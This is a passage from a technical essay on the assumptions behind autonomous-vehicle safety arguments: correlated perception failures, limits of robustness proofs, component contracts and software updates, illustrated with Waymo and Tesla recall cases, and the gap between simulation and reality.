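The first term is the rate that independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose a detector misses obstacles in 45% of foggy scenes, which make up 2% of all scenes, and in 0.1% of other scenes. It misses about 1% overall. Two such detectors that miss independently within each group of scenes would both miss in about 0.4% of all scenes, 40 times the 0.01% predicted by assuming independence overall.

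Different neural networks also tend to fail on the same inputs. In "Beyond accuracy" (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann compared errors image by image and found that convolutional networks with different architectures made remarkably similar errors, while the overlap between networks and people was little greater than chance. Adding a second network with a different architecture may therefore give less protection than its own error rate suggests, and adding a second copy of the same network gives none if both copies receive the same image.

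Diverse sensors have a better claim to independence because their difficulties have different physical causes. Cameras record brightness, lidar times reflected laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog that scatters light. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the formula to such cases in 1989. If A and B are different methods with difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the probability that both fail is

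E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative, so diverse channels can do better than independent ones. Suppose the camera has the same miss rates as before, and a radar misses 45% of obstacles in a different 2% of scenes, for example beside large metal structures, and 0.1% elsewhere. Both then miss in about 0.002% of scenes, a fifth of the rate expected if their misses were independent.

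In "Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog" (2020), Mario Bijelic, Tobias Gruber, Fahim Mannan and colleagues trained a network on clear-weather data from a camera, lidar, radar and an infrared camera. The network detected objects in fog and snow better than methods with fewer sensors or simpler fusion. Such gains depend on the network shifting its reliance to whichever sensor still works.

Sensor diversity has limits, however. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar because both use light. In "Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR" (2021), Yulong Cao, Ningfei Wang, Chaowei Xiao and colleagues designed solid objects whose shape made both a camera network and a lidar network miss them. They searched deliberately for such shapes, so their result shows that shared failures are possible but not how common they are. Sensors also usually feed the same software. In the Tempe crash, Uber's radar detected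 Elaine Herzberg in good time, and another sensor would not have corrected the tracking software's mistakes.

### Substitutes for an error bound

Since nobody can bound the error of a vision network over all images, researchers prove narrower properties. One is a Lipschitz limit, which caps how fast the output can change. If *f*(*x*) is the distance estimated from image *x*, then

|*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ L‖*x′* − *x*‖

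for any two images, where ‖*x′* − *x*‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. If engineers know the error on image *x*, and *d* and *d′* are the true distances in the two images, they can bound the error on the new image:

|*f*(*x′*) − *d′*| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *d*| + L‖*x′* − *x*‖ + |*d* − *d′*|

This bound holds, but its middle term is useful only if the new image is very close to a known one. Take a greyscale image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Dimming every pixel by 0.1 changes the image by 0.1 × √2,073,600 = 144 units. Erasing a child who covers 1,000 pixels and differs from the background by 0.3 changes it by about 9.5 units. By this measure, the slightly darker image is much farther from the original than the image without the child. A very small L would limit the error caused by dimming, but it would also prevent the network from responding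 to the child.

Sarah Dean, Nikolai Matni, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made better use of smoothness in "Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control" (2020). They assume that perception errors grow gradually as the vehicle moves away from positions covered by the training data, then design a controller that keeps the vehicle near those positions. Distances between vehicle positions are physically meaningful, and a few densely sampled positions can cover the region where the vehicle operates. The guarantee requires the scene's appearance to depend smoothly on the vehicle's position, so sudden fog or an unfamiliar object could invalidate it.

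A network is locally robust at an image if its classification stays the same for every image within a given radius. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) used randomised smoothing to make this provable for large networks. Their method adds random noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes the most common classification. If that classification has a probability of at least *p* > 0.5 under the noise, no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.84, the radius is about 0.5.

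In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used the method to certify correct answers for 71% of test images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, at a radius of 0.5. That was a major improvement, but the radius is tiny compared with changes on a road. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, a uniform change of total size 0.5 alters each of the 150,528 values by 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. If a change in cloud cover brightens the whole image by a single step, the new image is outside the certified region and the proof no longer applies, although the network may well still classify it correctly.

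A detector is calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is correct, so that nine in ten detections reported at 90% confidence are correct. Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss, Yu Sun and Kilian Weinberger (2017) found that modern networks tended to be overconfident, and that dividing their raw scores by one fitted number largely corrected this on data similar to that used for the fitting. Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig, Jie Ren and colleagues (2019) found that calibration gets worse as the data shift away from the training data, though groups of separately trained networks held up better than the other methods they compared.

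Even perfect calibration applies to only one detection at a time. Suppose the odds that an object is present start out even, and each of five images gives a confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the images were independent evidence, the combined odds would be 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if any mistake in one image would be repeated in all five, the last four add no evidence and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Calibration also doesn't cover objects the detector misses, because they have no confidence score.

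### A closed-loop study of an aircraft that taxis by camera

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental neural network used to steer an aircraft along a runway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A simple controller then steers to reduce both.

The effect of a perception error on such a loop depends mainly on how long the error lasts. In a simplified model, which is not TaxiNet's actual controller, the controller removes a tenth of the estimated offset at each step, so that *p*(*k*+1) = *p*(*k*) − 0.1(*p*(*k*) + *e*(*k*)), where *p* is the true offset and *e* is the error of the estimate. If the errors are independent from step to step with a standard deviation of 2 m, the aircraft's position varies around the centre line with a standard deviation of about 0.46 m. If the error stays at 2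 m, perhaps because of a shadow, the aircraft settles 2 m to one side.

In "Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models" (2021), Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer set out to verify a controller that guides an aircraft using runway images. Searching through all possible images is infeasible, so they trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few numbers that represent other variation. They joined this generator to the controller to form a system with few enough inputs for existing verification tools to handle. Using this combined system, they proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

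The proof does not assume that errors are independent, and it covers changes much larger than a single brightness step. But it applies only to images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore also measured how well the generator covers plausible images, which lets engineers test the remaining assumption on recordings.

In "Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems" (2023), Corina Păsăreanu, Ravi Mangal, Divya Gopinath and colleagues replaced a taxiing aircraft's camera and neural network with a table of probabilities. Based on a representative set of images, it gives the probability of every possible estimate for each true position. They could then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The model draws each step's error independently, so it treats a shadow that misleads the network for ten steps as ten unrelated errors. The calculated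 probability can therefore be much too low for failures that require several errors in a row.

Daniel Fremont, Johnathan Chiu, Dragos Margineantu and colleagues (2020) tested a version of TaxiNet in a flight simulator while varying conditions such as the time of day and the clouds. In some conditions, the aircraft deviated far from the centre line or left the runway. Retraining on such cases eliminated several failures. These results do not contradict the later proof, since the networks differed and the proof covers only the generator's images.

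### Chains and gates

A chain across a driveway is hard for several kinds of sensor to detect. It covers few pixels in a camera image. If neighbouring lidar beams are separated by 0.1°, they are about 5 cm apart at 30 m, so a thin chain can fall between them. Combining cameras, lidar and radar, as Waymo's cars do, may therefore give little protection against missing this kind of object.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles that ran software from before November 2024. NHTSA had identified seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system had detected the object or how it had responded, and left the field for the cause blank. The filing is therefore equally consistent with a weakness shared by the sensors and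 with a planner that treated a detected chain as harmless.

Waymo had installed new software across its whole fleet by 26 December 2024. It said the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but gave no rates. The collisions happened over two years, which suggests a persistent difficulty with a class of objects rather than random noise.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

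Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, relies on cameras alone. The company began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. On 18 March 2026, the US regulator upgraded its investigation of this software to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In each of the further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto reports that the agency is examining whether six more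 crashes are related. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

These crashes are relevant to the assumption that failures are independent. The vehicle detector and the software that checks visibility depend on the same cameras, so glare can disable the detector and mislead the check at the same time. The check also appears to be learned, since NHTSA, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks Tesla for the size of the check's training sets and its counts of false alarms and misses.

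According to Jalopnik, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended removing radar by writing that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. In theory, a second sensor with independent errors of known variance always helps, because the best combination of the two readings has variance 1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), which is smaller than either sensor's variance. Radar can make the result worse if the software uses a wrong model of the radar's errors, for example if it treats an echo from a bridge as a stopped car. Musk's claim may therefore have been correct for a particular system in good weather.

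The argument that radar adds little to a camera is weak in fog, where the camera's own errors grow. If the camera's standard deviation is 1 m and the radar's is 3 m, combining them reduces the error only to 0.95 m. If fog raises the camera's standard deviation to 10 m, adding radar reduces it to about 2.9 m. These numbers are illustrative, but NHTSA has asked for actual figures on how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It has also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

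Tesla has changed the system since the crashes. It concluded from its own analysis that an update to the visibility check might have affected three of the nine. It also said in 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the degradation from glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which vehicles had received it. The agency believes gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, so nine crashes are a poor basis for estimating a rate. Tesla's answers to the latest questions were due on 12 August, and no outcome was public by early December 2026.

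### An officer hidden by traffic

A Kalman filter can track a pedestrian who walks behind a van because it keeps predicting a position when no reading arrives. It predicts only the quantities its engineers chose to estimate. If these are positions and speeds, the filter does not store a police officer's order. The car's decisions then also depend on the assumption that the current view contains everything relevant that the filter has not stored.

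A crash on 8 May 2026, which led to Waymo's recall over hand-directed traffic, tested this assumption. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes the crash using the company's filing. The car had stopped at the line on an officer's signal, and crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection appeared clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

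This did not require a sensor malfunction. The officer and the other vehicle were both hidden, so better detection of visible objects would not have revealed either. TecnoAndroid concludes that the system did not remember the gesture. That is the most natural reading, but the software could also have stored the order and then treated the clear intersection as a sign that the order had expired.

Waymo began installing its software update for this problem in mid-September, four months after the crash, TecnoAndroid reports. Storing the order solves only part of the problem, because the officer may wave the car on while hidden, or may leave. The engineers also have to decide what the car should do if it cannot find the officer again, and how to make an order last long enough to prevent the same crash but not so long that the car blocks the intersection.

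## The assumption that sound components make a sound system, and that updates keep it so

One team may build the braking car's detector and another its brake controller. Each team can test its own part thoroughly, but the car stops in time only if the two parts also work together. The safety argument rests on the assumption that they do, and that they still will after either team releases a new version.

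### Contracts between components

A contract is a pair of statements about a component: what it assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for the claim that component M delivers the guarantee G whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. The assume-guarantee rule joins two such claims:

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ N ⟨A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true⟩ M ‖ N ⟨G⟩

M ‖ N means the two components working together, and "true" means that a component needs no assumption. If M delivers G whenever A holds, and N ensures A, then the two together deliver G. Neither team has to know how the other's component works.

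The brake controller guarantees that the car stops short of the obstacle, assuming that a report arrives while the obstacle is still at least 26.25 m away. The detector guarantees a report at 30 m, which satisfies the controller's assumption, so the car stops in time. Both contracts also contain conditions that neither component can ensure, such as a deceleration of 6 m/s². These become assumptions of the car as a whole.

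In a closed loop, components often depend on each other. A car's detector may work only below 15 m/s because its images blur at higher speeds, while the controller may keep the car below 15 m/s only if the detector reads the speed signs correctly. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy showed in 1981 that such circular reasoning can be sound if each component keeps its guarantee for one step longer than its assumption has held. If both guarantees hold at the start, they then hold at every later step. The argument works for guarantees that nothing bad happens, but not for guarantees that something eventually happens. For example, if two cars at a junction are each guaranteed to go once the other has gone, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee.

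Contracts also give an exact test for updates. A new version can replace an old one, with no change elsewhere, if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A better average isn't enough to pass. Suppose the old detector overestimates distances by 1 m on average and never by more than 3 m, while the new one averages 0.5 m but is occasionally 5 m too long. The new detector is more accurate on average, but its 5 m errors are too large for the braking car, which only tolerates overestimates below 3.75 m.

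The rule is hard to apply to a learned detector, which has no written specification to supply the guarantee. Engineers can derive the condition the controller needs by working backwards from the controller, and tools can do this automatically for some systems, but engineers still have to show that the detector meets that condition.

A statistical guarantee is easier to get, but it weakens as components accumulate. Suppose a car relies on eight learned components, and each meets its guarantee in 99.9% of approaches to an obstacle. All eight then meet their guarantees in at least 99.2% of approaches, however their failures are related, which leaves up to one approach in 125 without a guarantee. This bound holds only if engineers measured each 99.9% on the inputs that the component gets from other components in operation. If they tested the planner on hand-labelled positions, for example, its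 figure may not hold on the road, where the positions come from the detector.

### An accurate detector in a car that crashes

When components have no written guarantees, engineers often rely on scores instead. If the detector finds 95% of objects and the controller passes its tests, they may expect the car to be safe.

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) searched for counterexamples in simulated emergency braking systems. They simulated the first system with an imaginary classifier that is always right and again with one that is always wrong. Where the car was safe with the perfect classifier but crashed with the other, the outcome depended on the classifier, so they looked for misclassified images there, which is much faster than searching all possible images.

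This system uses radar up to 30 m and a camera beyond that, with the image classifier AlexNet processing the camera images. In one dim picture, AlexNet failed to recognise a stationary car in the middle of the road, and the simulated vehicle, which had started 40 m away at 25 mph, crashed. When the vehicle started 45 m away at the same speed, a misclassification did not cause a crash. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, but this didn't affect the outcome because the system doesn't use the camera at that range.

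For the second system, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise cows on the road. They used 800 of their 1,000 images for training, and the network classified 95% of the other 200 correctly. They then varied the cow's position, its orientation and the amount of red in the picture. Many of the misclassified images were similar in all three respects, and the car hit the cow in most of those that the team tried in the simulator. Because the errors cluster, a car approaching a cow in an unfavourable position may get several wrong answers in a row.

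AlexNet and Inception-v3 were trained on general photographs, and the cow detector was tiny, so these experiments don't indicate how often a commercial system would fail. They do show that a car can crash repeatedly despite a good validation score.

### Driving scores from recordings

A similar problem affects models that plan a car's path. In an open-loop test, researchers feed a model recorded sensor data and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the sensor data it receives next. Open-loop tests need far fewer resources, and researchers have long hoped their results would predict how well a model drives in closed-loop tests.

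*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an early study in which Codevilla and colleagues tested 45 models in both open and closed loop. Even the best open-loop measures only loosely predicted how well the models drove. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work with similar results. In a 2023 competition, the planner with the best open-loop score did poorly in closed loop. On another benchmark, a small network matched the best open-loop scores using only the car's own speed and acceleration as inputs, presumably because a car's motion over the next few seconds usually resembles its current motion.

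Wang and colleagues also compared published scores for seven models. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and higher is better.

| Model | Open-loop error (distance from the recorded path) | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 |
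| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 |

If a smaller error always meant better driving, the rank correlation would be −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, though the scores in the table give about −0.14. With only seven models, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

Newer open-loop tests correlate better with closed-loop driving scores. NAVSIM simulates each planned path for four seconds and gives it no points if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. Across eight models, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. The correlation was only 0.45 for the part that measures collisions and 0.83 for the part that measures progress along the route.

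The result for collisions is weak partly because the closed-loop driving score penalises slow driving. Wang and colleagues blame this penalty for SafeDrive's driving score, which was only the fifth best of the eight even though its collision score was the best. A closed-loop driving score is therefore an imperfect measure of safety too. Another reason for the weak result is that the collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

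*iPad* (2025) reports that across 20 saved versions of two variants of the same model, better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving. The paper suggests this may be because other vehicles in the open-loop test follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car does, whereas real drivers react.

Some evidence favours open-loop tests. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied traffic than older benchmarks, the model with the largest open-loop error also performed worst in closed loop, and two models did well in both tests. Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relation as models of one design grew, but not across designs. Open-loop scores may therefore help a developer compare versions of one model, but they are a poor basis for choosing between designs or arguing that a car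 is safe.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives four reasons for the disagreement. An open-loop test covers only situations that the human driver got into. It often penalises a path that differs from the driver's but is just as good. Recorded traffic typically doesn't respond to the car, and the test leaves out the controller and the vehicle's physics. A model that drives itself can get into very different situations from those the human driver met. According to *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a widely used driving model had far more near-collisions in simulation than its training data would suggest. Further training guided by the model's own drives raised its driving score by 5.3 points.

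A path planner usually outputs a series of points, and a controller steers through them. The controller assumes that the points form a drivable path, but nobody made this a requirement for the planner. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that open-loop training rewards points close to the human's path without requiring that a car can drive through them. If the points alternate between 10 cm left and 10 cm right of the path, the average error is only 10 cm, but a controller that tries to hit each one will swerve. The paper converts the planned points into a physically plausible path, and its method won a closed-loop driving competition.

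Current models still have this problem. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that open-loop scores have come close to human performance but are only a weak indicator of closed-loop ability. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that strong open-loop results do not carry over to safety-critical events.

### Detector errors that make no difference to the vehicle

Bad component scores can also be misleading. Many researchers have designed stickers and posters that make a detector overlook a stop sign. In "Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?" (2023), Ningfei Wang, Yunpeng Luo and colleagues tested representative earlier attacks of this kind on a complete driving system and found that none made the vehicle break a traffic rule.

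Earlier researchers had measured attack success image by image, without modelling how the vehicle approaches and brakes. A car that needs 26 m to stop has to detect the sign at about that distance, where the sign looks small. An attack that works only when the sign is close and looks large comes too late, because the car is already braking. In a 2025 study of commercial cars, Ningfei Wang and another group of colleagues found that many keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker has to hide the sign throughout the approach.

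But a vehicle won't always tolerate its detector's errors. A 2023 attack designed around the vehicle's motion and the apparent size of the sign raised the rate of violations by around 70%. The earlier attacks had failed because of how they happened to interact with the rest of the system. Engineers therefore cannot tell from a detector's score alone whether the vehicle is safe.

### Changing anything changes everything

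A test of the whole system applies only to the versions tested. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which holds because a learned model mixes all its inputs. Suppose a network estimates distance from an object's apparent size, height in the image and sharpness. If engineers install a sharper camera and retrain the network, the weights of all three inputs may change, so estimates can change even for objects whose sharpness is the same as before. The paper extends the principle to training settings, data selection and thresholds.

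They also warn about corrections that one team builds on top of another team's model. Suppose the braking car's detector reads distances 4 m too short, and the controller team adds 4 m to every reading. Later the detector team removes the error. The corrected readings are now 4 m too long, which is enough to make the car hit the obstacle even though the detector itself has improved.

A change can also invalidate an assumption without altering the component that relies on it. If an update to the route planner lets the braking car drive at 17 m/s instead of 15 m/s, the car needs about 32.6 m to stop, more than the detector's range of 30 m, even though the detector and brakes are the same.

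This assumption failed in conventional software long before machine learning was common. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 that converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit number. The value had always fitted on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the value overflowed and the guidance units shut down.

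### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's driving system also had features meant to move its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, that were about to move. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features caused no problem at stopped school buses until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions.

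Waymo rolled this release out broadly in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

In contract terms, the old rule's assumption was that the software predicts an obstruction only when a priority vehicle is trying to get past. The earlier predictions apparently satisfied this assumption at stopped school buses, and the new ones did not. This is an interpretation, and Waymo doesn't say in the filing which parts are learned. But it closely fits Sculley's principle, because a change to prediction made an unchanged rule dangerous.

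The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*ODI Resume*, 2025). That month, Waymo's engineers analysed a rising rate of such events and found the cause. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions.

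The fix made waiting for a school bus take priority over clearing the way. This is a sounder repair than adjusting the predictions, because a wrong prediction that the bus is trying to move should no longer make the car drive past it.

But the violations continued. In a letter to Waymo, the school district of Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes from the start of the school year to 20 November, or 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not have had the new software yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-run hours. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

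*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January 2026. That was four more in nine weeks that included school holidays, so the fix probably helped but did not fully solve the problem.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software relied on the assistant to answer correctly. This is another assumption at an interface, and the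 November fix to the car's priorities could not ensure that it held.

The August release may not explain every earlier case either. Atlanta's schools reported six violations between May and November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Some of these may have happened before the release.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and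 had received no citations since March. Waymo also wants further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

The fix may have worked even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix may be several times as long. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a person records it.

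### Retesting after every change

The standard protection against such faults is regression testing, in which engineers rerun the old tests after every change. For conventional software, they can often limit this to the parts that use the changed code. If any change affects the whole system, they have to retest all of it, and much of the evidence from earlier versions may no longer count.

An average score can also hide new errors. Suppose a new detector misses 4% of test objects instead of 5%, but half of its misses are objects that the old version found. The score has improved, but 2% of all test objects were found before and are now missed, and another component may have relied on detecting those objects. Sijie Yan, Yuanjun Xiong and colleagues (2021) call these cases negative flips and present training methods that reduce them. Engineers can at least count the flips and examine each one,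 which is more informative than comparing two averages.

Rare faults are harder to catch. Waymo says its vehicles encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to Blad. If a fault appears in one encounter in 1,000, a test suite with 200 randomly chosen bus stops has only an 18% chance of triggering it, and engineers would need about 3,000 stops for a 95% chance. An engineer who suspected that the new predictions might interact with the rule on priority vehicles could have found the fault with a few well-chosen scenes. Regression tests therefore work best when somebody has written down which components depend on the predictions.

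### Checks at the interface

Engineers can also install a runtime monitor that checks the data passing between components. At 15 m/s and 30 images a second, the braking car should get 0.5 m closer to a stationary obstacle with each image. If the reported distance jumps by 4 m, the monitor can detect the error. But if every reading is 4 m too long, the distances still shrink at the right rate and this check misses the error.

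The school-bus fault is the kind that an interface check could catch. An extended stop arm contradicts a prediction that the bus is trying to drive off, and software can detect the contradiction without any information about how either component works. But someone has to anticipate the contradiction, and the car has to recognise the stop arm. In the Austin case of 12 January, the question to the remote assistant suggests that the software had not confidently identified what it had detected.

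Developers can look for unexpected changes at an interface before they release an update. They can run the old and new predictors on the same recordings and count how often each classifies the car as impeding a bus. A sharp increase would give engineers a reason to look at those scenes, though they would still have to work out which predictor is right. Because the test compares only the predictors' outputs, it doesn't matter that the recorded traffic cannot react to the car.

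### Training the whole system at once

End-to-end training is one solution to mismatched components. Instead of building the components separately, developers optimise a single network, or several connected ones, for the final driving decision. The detecting part can then learn which errors matter for driving, and the planning part learns to cope with the detections it gets. Developers also don't have to decide in advance what information to pass between the parts. A hand-designed list of object positions may omit a driver's hand signal, but a trained connection can carry it if it helps to predict the right action.

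This removes some mismatches, but not all. The planner that produced undriveable points was an end-to-end model, and the problem arose at its remaining interface with the controller. *Lao Siji* describes a model built on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The model's additional closed-loop training covers only steering, and there is still a boundary between its learned planning and the control it inherits from openpilot.

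End-to-end training also removes places where engineers can check assumptions. A modular system has separate values for "stop arm extended" and "bus wants to move", so engineers can compare them, write contracts about them and find out which was wrong after an incident. An end-to-end network may represent this information only in patterns across thousands of numbers. Retraining may change any part of the network, so developers cannot reuse earlier test results on the grounds that a detector is unchanged.

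In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye raised a different objection to end-to-end training. They showed that for some problems it needs exponentially more examples than training separate components with meaningful outputs. The result covers constructed cases rather than driving in general, and Mobileye sells systems with such components. Recent end-to-end models perform well in closed-loop benchmarks, which suggests that ordinary driving does not require a prohibitive amount of data. However, the argument concerns the very low error rates that safety requires, which these benchmarks do not measure.

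Many developers now combine the two approaches by training the parts jointly while also making the network output objects, lanes and predicted movements that software and people can inspect. Inspecting these outputs isn't enough, because the planned path may not agree with them. For example, the outputs could include a school bus's extended stop arm while the planned path still goes past the bus, so a check has to compare the path with the outputs.

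## The assumption that tests and simulations predict behaviour in operation

The makers of the braking car cannot test it against every obstacle it will meet. They test some approaches to obstacles on a track and many more in a simulator, then infer from the results how often the car will fail on the street.

This inference can go wrong in two ways. Let f(*s*) be the probability that the real car fails in a situation *s*, such as a child stepping out at dusk, and g(*s*) the probability that the simulated car fails in it. Let P(*s*) be the share of tests that involve this situation and Q(*s*) its share of real driving. The failure rate in the tests then differs from the rate in operation by

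Σ P·g − Σ Q·f = Σ P·(g − f) + Σ (P − Q)·f

where each sum runs over all situations. The first term on the right is zero if the simulator is faithful. The second is zero if each situation is as common in the tests as on the street. A simulator may draw clouds badly without affecting the first term, provided that clouds don't change whether the car stops. In tests on real roads g equals f, so only the second term remains, along with the chance error of any finite sample.

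### Where a simulator departs from the world

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a model or simulator and how it behaves in the world. It can come from the vehicle's dynamics, its sensors, the timing of its software or the behaviour of other road users.

Suppose a simulator assumes the braking car decelerates at 6 m/s², but a real car with worn tyres decelerates at only 5.5 m/s² and needs 1.7 m more to stop. The simulator also leaves out a 0.1 s delay in the brakes, which adds another 1.5 m. Its images are cleaner than those of a real camera, so the real detector reports the obstacle at 29 m instead of 30 m. The simulated car stops 3.75 m short of the obstacle every time, but the three differences add up to 4.2 m, so the real car hits it.

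The gap can also widen after the tests. Khan and colleagues point out that wear, battery depletion and payload changes move a machine away from the values in its model. Di Placido and colleagues note, however, that the gap's effect can be neutral or even positive, for example when a simulated road is more slippery than the real one.

### The same tests in a simulator and on hardware

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated some of these sources by running matched tests in four set-ups. The tests used a small car with a camera and a depth sensor on two indoor tracks with obstacles.

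| Set-up | What the software senses | How the car moves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | Simulated images and distances | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated images and distances | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with virtual objects added | Real |
| Real world | Real sensor data | Real |

In hundreds of tests, pure simulation underestimated how much the car's behaviour varies. Using the real car with simulated images made the motion more realistic but left the gap between simulated and real perception. That gap contributed more to the differences in behaviour than the gap in motion. Mixed reality reproduced the real failures best. This ranking may not hold for full-size cars, because tyre grip and weight transfer matter much more at 60 km/h than they do for a small car on a track 4 m across.

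*Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier study, found a similar result when comparing a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulation built to match one particular machine. Critical shortcomings remained even though the twin was faithful, but for some test configurations the results transferred to the physical car and physical testing was unnecessary.

Daniel Fremont, Edward Kim and colleagues tested this assumption with a full-size car in "Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles" (2020). They searched a simulator for safe and unsafe encounters with a pedestrian, then repeated some of them on a test track. On the track, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. The simulator was therefore useful for finding dangerous cases. However, a safety case relies mainly on the safe results, and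 about one in fifteen of those was wrong. Both percentages are rough because there were few track runs.

### Tests that give a different verdict when repeated

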